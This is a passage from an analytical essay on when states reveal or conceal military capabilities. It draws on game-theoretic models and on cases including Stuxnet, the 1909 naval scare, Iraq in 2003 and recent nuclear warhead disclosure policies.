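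Some secrets fit neither condition. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimetr, which Mahnken likens to the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a device that retaliates automatically for a nuclear attack. Moscow kept Perimetr secret for some time, during which it could not deter anyone. Mahnken notes that governments often make choices about what to reveal or conceal by default, through classification rules and bureaucratic habit. Green and Long's theory may therefore be better as advice than as a prediction of what governments do.

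### A reveal-or-conceal calculation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a secret way to disable a rival's missiles. If it keeps the secret, the chance of war is 10% and its losses in a war would be 50. If it reveals the secret, the rival becomes more cautious and the chance of war falls to 6%, but its losses in a war would be 100 if the rival has fully countered the capability.

| Choice | Chance of war | Cost of a war | Expected cost |
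|---|---|---|---|
| Conceal | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| Reveal; countermeasures always work | 6% | 100 | 6 |
| Reveal; countermeasures work half the time | 6% | 75 | 4.5 |

If c is the chance that the rival's countermeasures work, revealing the capability has an expected cost of 0.06 × (50 + 50c), or 3 + 3c. Concealing it has an expected cost of 5, so revealing is better when c is below two thirds. A capability that the state can replace is safer to reveal. If a second method would hold the cost of war to 80 even after the rival had countered the first, revealing would have an expected cost of at most 4.8, which is better than concealment whatever the value of c.

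The table favours revealing in one respect, because it keeps the chance of war at 6% even after the rival has found a countermeasure. Green and Long point out that a countermeasure can remove a capability's deterrent value as well as its military value. If the chance of war then returns to 10%, the expected cost after a successful countermeasure is 10. Revealing therefore has an expected cost of 3(1 − c) + 10c, where c is the chance that the countermeasure succeeds. This is below the expected cost of 5 from concealment only if c is less than about 29%. If countermeasures work half the time, revealing costs 6.5 and concealment is better. A rival that is unsure whether its countermeasure will work should stay cautious, which brings the outcome closer to the table's, but it has less reason for caution after a successful test.

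A rival may also copy a revealed capability that it cannot counter. In the exchange *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), David Allison and Stephen Herzog responded to Green and Long by raising the risk that clandestine technology will spread. In the table's last row, if the rival's copy raised the cost of war from 75 to 85, revealing would cost 5.1 and concealment would be slightly better. The harm could be larger, since other countries may copy the technology too and the table covers war with only one rival. It would be smaller for something like a stealth bomber, because copying one takes an advanced aircraft industry as well as the idea.

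Concealment can also weaken the capability it protects. Holmes objects that a weapon kept completely secret is likely to perform badly, because its users never practise with it in realistic conditions. Mahnken gives the example of the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun that France developed in the 1860s. The army kept it so secret that it had little opportunity to work out how to use it, and the gun had minimal impact on the Franco-Prussian War. Today many players in classified American war games lack access to the relevant secret programmes. One war-gamer called the capabilities "magic pixie dust", because players have to trust that they exist and will work.

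If lack of practice raised the calculation's cost of war under concealment from 50 to more than 60, revealing would be better even in the table's middle row, where the rival is certain to counter the capability. But crews can practise without telling the enemy. The United States kept the F-117, its first operational stealth aircraft, secret for the first years of its service, reportedly with extensive and costly security. Holmes's objection therefore applies more strongly to hiding a weapon from one's own officers than to hiding it from a rival.

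### How long to wait

A government that conceals a capability today can still reveal it later, when more is at stake. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studied when to use double agents, broken codes and new weapons, given that using them risks exposing them. In his model, the best policy is to wait until the stakes reach a set threshold and then use the resource.

Axelrod uses a dice game to illustrate the cost of waiting. His figures fit a game in which the player, after each roll, either collects the number rolled in dollars and faces an even chance of the game ending, or pays half that number to roll again. On average, a player who collects on every roll wins $7, one who waits for a three or higher wins $8.25, the highest average possible, and one who waits for a six loses $3.

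Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to weapons that exploit flaws in a rival's software. They define stealth, S, as the chance that a resource will still work next year if its owner uses it now, and persistence, P, as the chance that it will still work if its owner doesn't. Let h be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G the average gain when they do, and w the value today of a dollar next year. The value of the resource is then

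V = hG / [1 − wP + hw(P − S)].

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and w is 0.9. With a persistence of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.4, the owner does best to wait for stakes of at least 3, which makes the resource worth 5.77. With a persistence of 0.1 and a stealth of 0.05, the owner should use it at once, however low the stakes. Waiting makes most sense when use is likely to expose the resource, the resource would otherwise last, and rare events matter far more than ordinary ones.

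Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's nuclear enrichment plant at Natanz. The worm relied on four previously unknown software flaws, so its persistence was probably low, but its designers hid it well enough to avoid detection for 17 months. The stakes were also high. Under the model, such a weapon is best used as soon as possible, which is apparently what the attackers did. This is weak support for the model, because Axelrod and Iliev judged the worm's persistence and the stakes after they knew what had happened.

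Revealing a capability to deter a rival is also a way of using it. American leaders must have hoped that their ability to track submarines would stay secret for longer than it did, and they lost the secret to spies without having gained any deterrence from it. A government that suspects a leak has more reason to reveal a capability while it still works. Axelrod adds that long periods of peace can have a similar effect. If a secret is equally likely to get out in any year and important events are many years apart, the secret may not last until the next event, so its owner has an incentive to use it in peacetime, for example to influence the rival's defence spending.

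### Looking weak on purpose

The strong defender in the earlier bargaining example neither gained nor lost by proving its strength. Slantchev (2010) argues in *Feigning Weakness* that revealing strength can leave a defender worse off, because an opponent that knows it faces a strong enemy will prepare harder for war if bargaining fails.

His main example is China's entry into the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950 American-led United Nations forces were advancing into North Korea, and China wanted to stop them. It issued warnings through its state media and through a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted, but showed few signs of mobilising. In late November American commanders estimated that at most 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were facing more than 440,000 UN troops. China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They took winding mountain roads and hid by day, and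 any unit that had to march in daylight had orders to stand still when an aircraft appeared. On 24 November General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, began an offensive that he expected to end the war by Christmas, but the Chinese defeated it.

Troop numbers are not normally a clandestine capability, but China's were in the Korean War, because UN aircrews could have destroyed the Chinese columns if they had found them. MacArthur had assured President Truman that if the Chinese tried to intervene "there would be the greatest slaughter".

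In Slantchev's model, a state that may be strong or weak makes a demand. If its opponent refuses, war follows, and the opponent must decide whether to buy extra forces before it starts. Suppose these forces would cost 10% of the value of the prize. They would reduce a weak state's chance of winning from 30% to 25%, which isn't worth the cost, but they would reduce a strong state's from 70% to 50%, which is. If q is the opponent's estimate of the chance that the state is strong, the forces are worth buying when 20q + 5(1 − q) ≥ 10, which means q must be at least one third. A strong state that keeps q below one third enters the war with a 70% chance of winning instead of 50%.

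A strong state wants to look strong while it is bargaining and weak if the bargaining fails. Slantchev shows that it will sometimes make the smaller demand that a weak state would make. It gets a worse settlement if the opponent accepts, but has the advantage of surprise if the opponent refuses. The opponent therefore can't safely take silence or a modest demand as proof of weakness. Slantchev also concludes that democracies might be at a serious disadvantage in a crisis, because they find it hard to conceal their resolve.

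Concealment may have deprived China of a chance to avoid the war. Schelling thought that if the Chinese had entered North Korea early and openly, the UN command might have been content with what it had already won. Slantchev accepts that the value of surprise does not fully explain the secrecy, since a government that would rather deter its enemy than fight should show its army. Some historians argue that China wanted to fight, but he rejects this. His explanation works best if Chinese leaders thought the Americans might well advance even if they saw the Chinese army. An open deployment would then have exposed Chinese troops to bombing for little gain.

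### Revealing a secret weapon in a crisis

*Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen, 2024), the study of crisis bargaining mentioned earlier, identifies crises in which a state should instead reveal a secret weapon. Jensen and several co-authors wrote it for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Their model has two states, an aggressor and a defender, in a long competition where each regards the other's gain as its own loss. Neither knows the other's full strength.

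If one state is much stronger than its rival believes, it can reveal a new weapon instead of applying direct military pressure. This works only if the rival notices the weapon and understands what it implies about the balance of power. If the two are about equally strong and one is taking reckless risks, perhaps because its leaders think they are losing ground, the other can reveal a weapon to make those leaders reconsider and to buy time for negotiation. A state can also reveal a new weapon to compensate for poor results in a different war, which may have lowered its rivals' opinion of its forces. Jensen expected Russia to show off new weapons more than the United States in the years after 2024 because its army had performed poorly in Ukraine.

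The study describes its model only in words, so readers can't check how far the results depend on particular assumptions. It applies the model to imagined crises over Taiwan and in the South China Sea, which illustrate the reasoning but do not test it. The advice about reckless rivals seems the most doubtful, because it relies on leaders who have misjudged the odds to interpret a new weapon correctly, and Jensen says the revealing state would need extensive intelligence about them. The advice to a much stronger state also conflicts with Slantchev's argument, since a state with a large hidden advantage may have the most to gain from surprise.

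Mahnken is more sceptical about disclosure during crises in general. He thinks unveiling a weapon is unlikely to override the political motives behind a conflict already developing, and that disclosure in peacetime will probably be more effective. In peacetime a rival has longer to absorb the news, but also to find a countermeasure.

### Showing the effect and hiding the mechanism

A government can avoid part of this problem by showing what a capability does without showing how it works. Holmes suggests that a navy could convince others that it can hit ships hundreds of miles away while keeping the technical details of its missiles and sensors secret. In 2014 the US Air Force acknowledged a secret group of satellites that watch other satellites in high orbit, in part to deter hostile acts against American ones. Countries planning such acts learned that they might be detected, without necessarily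 learning how to avoid it.

The United States apparently spread false information about its stealth aircraft as well as concealing them. The Farewell Dossier, obtained by French intelligence, revealed most of what the KGB was collecting about Western technology. According to Green and Long, the Americans allegedly used it to work out what the Soviets wanted to know and then to mislead them. In 1986 a US Air Force officer helped catch a Soviet air attaché who was looking for information on stealth. One of the chief architects of the CIA's deception campaign has claimed, citing unclassified sources, that the Pentagon released misleading information about stealth aircraft. Green and Long think this information probably contained enough truth to persuade the Soviets that stealth was real, but not enough to help them defeat it.

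A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence that the Soviets had a system for countering stealth. It also said that what they knew had helped them anticipate future threats and possibly focus their research, so the partial disclosure had given them some advantage. Countermeasures can take a long time to appear, and in 1999 a Serbian missile crew shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft. The benefit of the disclosure is harder to establish than the harm. Green and Long say only that it may have bolstered deterrence, and they do not identify anything that Soviet leaders refrained from doing because of it.

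### Disclosure meant to make a rival spend

Mahnken argues that a state can reveal a capability in order to provoke countermeasures, if they cost the rival a lot and achieve little. He calls this selective disclosure. Secrecy would instead delay the rival's response. He recommends thinking of the competition as three moves, in which a government acts, its rival responds, and the government takes advantage of the response. One of his tests for revealing a capability is therefore how quickly and easily its owner can take the next step.

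A government can reveal a capability even if it has no military future. Mahnken calls a demonstration a "dead end" if it leads a rival into unproductive research, and a "divestiture" if it gets the last value out of a capability that is becoming obsolete. He thinks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the armed services' laboratories probably have cancelled projects they could use this way. A government could also demonstrate that it can strike deep inside a rival's territory, to get the rival to spend more on defending its interior and less on forces near its borders.

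Mahnken counts the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft among the American successes against the Soviet Union. Both aircraft threatened to reduce the value of Soviet air defences, and the powerful organisation that ran those defences had an obvious interest in asking for better ones. But the Soviet Union had spent heavily on air defence long before it heard of stealth, so measuring what the disclosures cost it would require knowing what it would have spent without them.

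A government that reveals a capability to influence a rival's spending also has to predict how the rival will respond. Mahnken says that the United States took decades to understand Soviet decision-making in depth, and that it knows less about China and Russia today than it did about the Soviet Union late in the Cold War. If the United States misjudges either country, a demonstration meant to make that country buy radars could lead it to buy more missiles.

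## When publication or secrecy alarms a rival

A government may hide its build-up to avoid alarming a rival, but this works only if the rival doesn't notice the build-up or underestimates it. A rival that suspects a build-up will guess at what it can't see, and it may guess far too high, as American officials did with Soviet missiles.

### The deterrence model and the spiral model

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two accounts of how states react to a rival's strength. In the deterrence model, the danger comes from an aggressor who thinks its opponents are weak or irresolute, so those opponents should arm and make their strength known. In the spiral model, the rival is mainly afraid. It sees the other state's new arms as preparation for an attack and builds more of its own, which the other state then takes as proof of hostility.

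In both the deterrence and spiral models, war results from a mistake about what will make the other side comply, according to a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions to an aggressor who only wants more, while in the spiral model it threatens a frightened state that concessions would have calmed. The same published figure could therefore prevent a war with one rival and help cause a war with another. In *THREE TYPES OF SPIRALS*, Van Evera complains that Jervis never specified what a spiral consists of, and defines it broadly as any self-reinforcing conflict.

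Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist, had earlier written equations for arms races. He said they described what "people would do if they did not stop to think". Poast (2021) points out in *To understand international politics, you need to "think about thinking"* that Jervis took up this remark. In a simplified version of the equations, each of two countries wants 50 units of arms plus a fraction r of whatever it believes the other has. If both know the true figures, each settles at 50/(1 − r), which is 100 units when r is 0.5 and 500 when r is 0.9. If r reaches 1, the race never settles.

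If both countries keep their figures secret and each overestimates the other by 20%, the effective fraction becomes 1.2r. With r at 0.5, the countries settle at 125 units, not much worse than before. With r at 0.9, the effective fraction is 1.08 and the race has no limit. If they instead underestimate each other by 20% with r still at 0.9, they settle at about 179 units, far below the 500 they would reach with accurate figures. Secrecy can therefore calm a race, but a modest overestimate does great harm when two rivals react strongly to each other.

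The historical record probably makes secrecy look more alarming to rivals than it is, because a build-up that a rival underestimates causes no scare for historians to study. The Chinese army that entered North Korea undetected in 1950 alarmed no one in time to prepare, but it then launched a surprise attack, so the case does not show secrecy keeping the peace.

### What the rival has to believe

A rival will hold back, race or attack depending on whether it thinks it can catch up and whether it thinks the builder will stop.

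In the example below, the rival loses 10 by racing and 30 by attacking at once. Racing removes the danger if the rival catches up. A rival that doesn't catch up loses 50 if the builder keeps going, or 5 in influence if the builder stops. "Can catch up" means an 80% chance of catching up, and "can't" means 10%. "Will probably stop" means a 90% chance that the builder stops, and "probably won't" means 30%.

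| What the rival believes | Cost of holding back | Cost of racing | Cost of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't catch up; the builder will probably stop | 9.5 | 18.6 | 30 |
| It can catch up; the builder will probably stop | 9.5 | 11.9 | 30 |
| It can catch up; the builder probably won't stop | 36.5 | 17.3 | 30 |
| It can't catch up; the builder probably won't stop | 36.5 | 42.9 | 30 |

The rival is least dangerous when it believes that it can't catch up and that the builder will stop. If it can't catch up and expects the builder to keep going, a large published figure makes attacking its least bad option. The deterrence model describes the first situation, but a government that publishes only the size of its force leaves the rival to guess whether the build-up will stop.

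A promise to stop also has to set a stopping point that the rival can tolerate. If the rival would still lose 20 rather than 5 after the builder stopped, it would lose 23 by holding back and 14.6 by racing, so a rival that could catch up would race. Britain's position before the First World War was close to this.

### Germany's published schedule

Germany made the planned size of its navy public in the Navy Laws of 1898 and 1900, which, with later amendments, fixed the number of ships and the age at which they would be replaced. Hansard's *House of Commons* (1910) records the totals planned for 1920, including 38 battleships under 20 years old, 20 armoured cruisers and 144 destroyers.

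Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Navy Office from 1897, legislated so far ahead partly because a fixed programme made it hard for the Reichstag, the German parliament, to cut the navy each year. He also argued that Germany could deter Britain with a smaller fleet than Britain's, an idea historians call the risk theory. The fleet had to be large enough that Britain could defeat it only by losing so many ships that other navies would then threaten British control of the sea. He expected Britain to avoid a war with Germany as a result, and perhaps to make concessions. According to an account on the website Weapons and Warfare, some historians have preferred other explanations of the fleet, such as the defence of German trade and colonies, or Tirpitz's struggles with rival naval offices.

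The theory could work only if Britain knew that a strong German fleet was coming, so a public schedule suited it. But for years the fleet would be large enough to worry Britain and too small to deter it. Tirpitz called this period the danger zone, and the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online reports that Germans feared an imminent British attack. A builder in that position wants its rival to believe the force will be completed but pay little attention to it until then.

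British officials soon concluded from the German fleet's composition that it was "designed for a possible conflict with the British Fleet", according to an assessment quoted in Scapaflow 1919's *Building the German Fleet*. Britain depended on the sea for its food, so even the published total was hard to accept. It also had the means to compete in shipbuilding. According to Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, had long assumed that British yards could build more warships than any rival and finish them sooner, even if they started later.

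Germany also changed the schedule, enlarging the programme in 1906 and speeding up construction in 1908. A writer in The Spectator (1908) complained that the original outline had already changed greatly and expected further changes. A promise to stop at 38 battleships was less reliable because the Reichstag could vote for more.

Even so, publication did not by itself produce an all-out race. Hansard's *shipbuilding naval policy* records a count by Reginald McKenna, the First Lord of the Admiralty, the cabinet minister in charge of the navy. Over three years, British yards began three, three and two large armoured ships, while German yards began one, five and five. The British government was deliberately building less in the hope that others would too.

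The schedule also gave the Admiralty an innocent explanation for the worrying news, in the winter of 1907–08, that Krupp, which made the German navy's heavy guns, was greatly enlarging its works. McKenna told Parliament that the 1908 amendment required such an expansion, and that nothing had suggested Germany would build ahead of the dates in its law, as Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1909) records.

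### The scare of 1909

The most important ships were dreadnoughts. These were heavily gunned battleships and battle cruisers of a type that Britain introduced in 1906, and they made older ships obsolete. The historian Sondhaus compares the counting of these ships to later counts of nuclear warheads.

Rumours that Germany would start building ships early circulated in Berlin in July 1908. On 13 October the *Berliner Tageblatt* newspaper reported that shipyards already had orders for two battleships that were not due until after 1 April 1909. Captain Herbert Heath, the British naval attaché, confirmed the story and then reported that the yards were collecting materials. His requests to visit the Schichau yard in Danzig were refused, which he took as a sign that Germany had something to hide.

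The Admiralty turned to Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who managed shipbuilding and guns at the arms company Vickers. The Schichau yard turned him away too, so he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw a large battleship being built on a slip where he had expected a small cruiser. Dawson also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour plate, for the second half of 1909, roughly what the main British arms firms together used in a year.

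Dawson's company would profit from a larger British programme, but the Admiralty trusted him. It had asked for confirmation "from an unprejudiced source" when H. H. Mulliner, the manager of another arms firm, sent it similar information about Krupp. Dawson and Heath were right on the main point. At the end of March 1909 Tirpitz admitted to the Reichstag that he had promised two contracts months early, one to Schichau and one to Blohm & Voss in Hamburg. Seligmann uses this admission to reject the claim by David Lloyd George, the finance minister, that the evidence was "contractors' gossip".

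The Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships begun early would be finished early. Based on the published schedule, it had expected Germany to have at most 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, against 18 for Britain. It now forecast 17 and thought 21 possible. Germany actually had ten, three fewer than even the earlier figure, and did not reach 21 until after the war began.

Seligmann's explanation is that British visitors had seen the excellent German yards and gun factories but not what slowed them down. Philip Dumas, Heath's predecessor, thought that six yards could each complete a battleship in two years if speed was the priority. In practice, German yards took 36 to 40 months because the navy changed designs during construction and inspected parts late, and the combine of Krupp and Dillinger, which made almost all its armour, rarely delivered on time.

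The British government also had little time to wait for better evidence. Captain Edmond Slade, the director of naval intelligence, calculated that Germany could now start its ships about 14 months before Britain ordered the corresponding ones. Britain might be unable to make up the time it lost waiting for proof, especially if German yards now built as fast as British ones.

When McKenna presented his plans to Parliament in March 1909, he said the government no longer knew how fast Germany was building, though it had recently thought it did (The Spectator, 1909). He asked for four dreadnoughts and for authority to order four more if necessary. The opposition demanded all eight at once, under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait." McKenna refused to publish the Admiralty's estimate of how fast Germany could build, so the public could not check the forecast of 17.

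Germany tried to calm Britain in private. According to Papers Past's *BRITAIN'S NEED*, Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told the Commons that Germany had given a verbal but definite declaration that it would not have 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912. Ten ships in the spring is consistent with that promise. But in a debate reported by Papers Past, the opposition objected that a diplomatic declaration could become obsolete in a week, while a battleship took two years to build. Admiral Fisher, the professional head of the navy, told a royal secretary that Britain needed "a large margin against lying".

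The government confirmed the second four ships in July. McKenna gave several reasons, including new Italian and Austrian programmes and the eleven large ships that Germany had begun while Britain began eight. He mentioned the one German ship begun a year ahead of its programme, but did not say that Germany was about to have 17 dreadnoughts. In August the *Cologne Gazette* also admitted the early start (*THE GERMAN NAVY*, Papers Past). The scare had helped the Admiralty obtain eight ships, but the case for them also included the German ships already begun in the normal way. By March 1910 McKenna was asking for £40.6 million for the navy, which he called a "gigantic total" (Hansard, 1910).

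### Did Tirpitz order early to save money?

Tirpitz told the Reichstag that he had promised the two contracts early to get a better price. One version of the story adds that the shipyards were about to collude on prices and he acted to stop them. Seligmann reports only the better price, so the claim about collusion needs other evidence.

The rest of Tirpitz's account fits a buyer who cared more about price than speed. He said that the yards would get no money until the Reichstag voted it, and that the navy expected delivery 36 months after the official contract date of 1 April 1909. Neither ship entered service early. Hansard (1909) records that, according to the German press, the other two ships of that year's programme would not go out to tender until late summer, which would be odd in a crash programme. Dumas had offered another explanation in August 1908, telling the Admiralty that Germany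 wanted to keep shipyard workers employed during a depression. A yard short of work would probably have accepted a lower price, so both explanations could be right.

Tirpitz had an obvious interest in giving a harmless explanation. Sir Alfred Winsloe, a member of the Admiralty's board, wrote privately that the German government had been lending the contractors money to advance work on the ships, which contradicts Tirpitz's explanation. In July McKenna still insisted that the only explanation for the early start was a wish to finish the ship as soon as possible.

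The completion dates support Tirpitz's claim about speed but do not prove his motive. If he was telling the truth, his attempt to hold down costs helped persuade Britain to order more dreadnoughts, and any saving on two contracts was small compared with the cost of facing those ships. He would have done better to announce the contracts and the delivery dates in the autumn of 1908. His silence was more damaging because the published schedule allowed British officials to treat two early contracts as a broken promise.

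### Attacking a state that is not arming

Britain reacted to uncertainty by building ships, but a more powerful state might attack instead. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies a state that is considering a secret military investment, such as a nuclear weapons programme, which would shift the balance of power in its favour. A stronger rival must decide whether to start a preventive war, one meant to stop the other side from becoming stronger later.

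In a small example game, the powerful state loses 20 if it attacks and 50 if it lets the weaker state acquire the weapons. The weaker state loses 10 by arming and gains 40 if it finishes without being attacked. An attack stops any weapons programme and does the weaker state the same damage whether or not it was arming.

Debs and Monteiro find that peace prevails when the investment is perfectly transparent. If the powerful state can see everything, it would attack if the weaker state armed, because a loss of 20 is better than a loss of 50. The weaker state knows this, so it doesn't arm and there is no war.

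If the powerful state can see nothing, it can't follow a fixed rule. Were it never to attack, the weaker state would gain by arming. But a weaker state that always armed would invite an attack, and one that never armed would give the powerful state no reason to attack, which would make arming attractive again. The only stable outcome is one in which each side is unpredictable:

- The weaker state arms with a probability of 40%. The powerful state then expects to lose 0.4 × 50 = 20 by waiting, the same as by attacking.
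- The powerful state attacks with a probability of 75%. The weaker state then expects to gain 0.25 × 40 = 10 by arming, exactly what arming costs.

War breaks out three times in four, and 60% of the attacks hit a state that is not arming. If the cost of attacking falls to 10, the weaker state arms only 20% of the time, but the powerful state attacks just as often, so 80% of its attacks hit a state that is not arming. Debs and Monteiro likewise conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to target states that are not arming. The exact percentages depend on invented numbers, but a weaker state that is not arming can still be attacked if it can't prove that it isn't.

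Inspectors could prevent this war without being perfect. Suppose they catch a fraction x of attempts to arm and raise no false alarms, and the weaker state loses 30 if attacked. Arming then leaves it worse off on average if 40(1 − x) − 30x − 10 is below zero, which requires x to exceed about 43%. The powerful state can then wait for the inspectors to find something, but only if it believes that the inspectors are good enough and that the weaker state believes this too.

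### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003. American leaders expected a quick war and thought an Iraqi nuclear weapon would be very dangerous, so the costs they expected resembled those in the game. International inspectors were absent from Iraq from the end of 1998 until November 2002. In October 2002, most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Their evidence was ambiguous, and after the invasion American-led investigators concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Friedman (2014), in *War and Chance*, lists overestimating the chance that Saddam Hussein was pursuing such weapons among the period's notable failures of judgement.

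In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many prohibited weapons without inspectors present, so it could not later account for them convincingly. Saddam also seems to have wanted to keep Iran unsure of what weapons he had.

The return of inspectors to Iraq before the war is a problem for this explanation. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States attacked less than two weeks later, when its uncertainty should have been falling. American officials could answer that Iraq had deceived inspectors before, notably about biological weapons. That would mean they expected inspectors to catch too few attempts to build weapons, and better access would have helped only if it changed that expectation.

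Others deny that uncertainty about Iraq's weapons was the main cause of the war. The United States had declared a policy of removing Saddam in 1998, and after the September 2001 attacks some officials wanted to remove him for reasons beyond his weapons. If they would have attacked even an Iraq that had proved it was disarmed, then secrecy did not cause the war, and Saddam would have had little reason to be open.

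In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), David Lake objects that leaders on both sides held mistaken beliefs and did not revise them, whereas such models assume careful calculation. American leaders, for example, badly underestimated the cost of occupying Iraq. That mistake is consistent with Debs and Monteiro's game, in which a war expected to cost little is more likely to be fought against an unarmed target. But the game does not account for the leaders' failure to learn, which suggests that publishing accurate figures would have done less good than the theory implies.

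Such wars are rare, and uncertainty about future power may be one reason. *Peaceful Uncertainty* criticises models of war that assume states know how power is about to shift. In its own model, states have to estimate the shift from past and present capabilities and keep revising their estimates, and war is less common. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, two months before the invasion of Iraq, and the United States did not attack it. The game can explain this if war against North Korea looked too costly, but a theory that needs a separate estimate of costs for every case is hard to refute. Iraq shows that a powerful state can attack a country that isn't arming, plausibly in part because it fears hidden weapons programmes, but the case doesn't show how often secrecy leads to war.

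### Alarm from the figure and alarm from its absence

Some of Britain's alarm in 1909 came from the naval programme that Germany had published. Grey told the Commons that the completed programme would produce "a Fleet more powerful than any the world had yet seen", according to The Spectator (1909). He objected to the fleet that Germany openly intended to build, so more openness about contracts would not have reassured him. Only a smaller programme, or an agreement to limit it, could have met his objection.

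The forecast rose from 13 ships to 17 because of what Germany had left out. An early announcement would probably have made the increase smaller, but would not have prevented it. Gerald Spicer, a Foreign Office clerk, wrote that what mattered was "what [the Germans] can do when the need arises", not what they said they had done or intended. Someone who reasons this way will discount any figure that the builder can change faster than others can respond. Regular visits to the yards might have helped more, because visitors would have seen how slowly the ships were progressing.

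Almost all the alarm about nuclear weapons in Iraq came from missing information. Iraq had none, so publishing an accurate count could not have frightened the United States, though it might have emboldened Iran. The difficulty was convincing anyone that the count was true.

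## Ceilings, private exchanges and silence about nuclear arsenals

A government can partly disclose how many weapons it has by publishing the figure late, rounding it, stating only a maximum, or giving the count to a rival in private. Nuclear arsenals are useful for comparing disclosure policies, because the countries that have them have chosen different ones and several have changed theirs since 2010.

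Suppose a country had 225 warheads a year ago and has 245 today. The table lists what a rival would learn from each kind of disclosure if it believed the figures.

| Form | What the rival learns about level | What it learns about pace |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number every year | 245 | 20 a year |
| Number a year late | 225 a year ago | The earlier rate, but not a recent change |
| Ceiling of 260 | No more than 260 | Only that growth must stop at 260 |
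| Range | Somewhere between two numbers | Little in one year, more over a decade |
| Private exchange | 245, for that rival only | 20 a year, for that rival only |
| Inspection | Whether a declared figure is true at the sites visited | Whether anything has changed there since the last visit |
| Silence | Only what its own intelligence can find | The same |

A government that publishes only a range for its warhead count can hide a short, fast build-up more easily than a long one. If it says "200 to 250" one year and "220 to 270" the next, the arsenal may have shrunk by up to 30 warheads or grown by up to 70. If the two statements are ten years apart, the average change is between a cut of three warheads a year and an increase of seven.

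A state that announces a ceiling also promises not to exceed it. A rival that would tolerate 260 warheads but not 500 may care more about this promise than about the current count. Germany's naval schedule was a weak promise of this kind.

### Exact totals and movable ceilings

The United States has published exact warhead totals, but late and irregularly. In May 2010 the Obama administration announced that the military stockpile had held 5,113 warheads in September 2009. The total left out several thousand retired warheads waiting for dismantlement. The administration said openness would help stop the spread of nuclear weapons and prepare the way for further cuts. Some officials had reportedly feared that the total would reveal something about warhead design, because terrorists could use it to work out how little nuclear material a warhead needs.

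The first Trump administration declined to release the US stockpile total for 2018, saying publicly only that it could not declassify the number. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that estimates nuclear arsenals, replied that Washington was giving up its standing to criticise Russian and Chinese secrecy. The Biden administration published the missing figures in 2021. The stockpile had fallen by less than 2%, from 3,822 warheads in September 2017 to 3,750 in September 2020, so a rival that took the silence as a sign of a build-up would have been wrong. The total for September 2023, released in July 2024, was 3,748 and appears to be the latest official one.

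Britain has relied more on ceilings. In 2010 it had a maximum of 225 warheads and planned to lower this to 180 by the mid-2020s. It also said no more than 120 would be operationally available and a submarine on patrol would carry at most 40. In March 2021 the government raised the overall ceiling to 260 and stopped publishing its operational and deployed numbers. It cited a worsening security environment and said ambiguity would complicate a potential attacker's calculations. A United Nations spokesman objected that the increase went against Britain's obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose nuclear members promise to pursue disarmament. British diplomats answered that 260 was a ceiling, not a target.

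Five years later the Federation of American Scientists put Britain's arsenal at 225 warheads, as Flatoff reports in *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). If that figure is right, rivals could infer very little about the arsenal's actual size from the new ceiling, which indicated only how large it might become.

The operational numbers probably mattered more to a rival than the ceiling did. A country building missile defences could use the figure of 40 warheads per submarine to decide how many interceptors to buy, so Britain had a plausible military reason to withhold it. It is less clear that withholding it does much for deterrence, since a government willing to risk 40 nuclear explosions on its territory seems unlikely to be deterred by the possibility of 60.

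### Silence from France and China

On 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in France's warheads and announced, "We will no longer communicate on the figures of our nuclear arsenal." France had about 290 warheads at the time, according to the estimate Flatoff cites. French presidents had kept to a ceiling of 300 for nearly two decades, and the last increase had been in 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* (2026).

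France sizes its force by the damage it must be able to inflict, so it has reason to add warheads when a rival improves its missile defences. CSIS thinks France is withholding the number of warheads to restore a "fear factor" and to make adversaries less certain in their planning. It also thinks 290 warheads might have been enough to deter adversaries, and that France wanted a larger force partly to reassure European allies. But the size of the increase can do little to reassure those allies unless France tells them in private what it is.

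Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) likewise describes the end of disclosure as a way to restore uncertainty to deterrence. Its main reservation is that most conflicts stay below the nuclear threshold, so the policy may have little effect unless Europe also improves its conventional forces. The objection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty applies to France as much as to Britain.

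Macron told rivals that France's arsenal would grow, but not how large it would be or how fast it would grow, much as Wood had done with aircraft production in 1939. France has closed the plants that made its nuclear weapons material, so existing stocks limit how far the arsenal can grow. But a Russian planner would have to estimate those stocks too, and might guess high to be safe.

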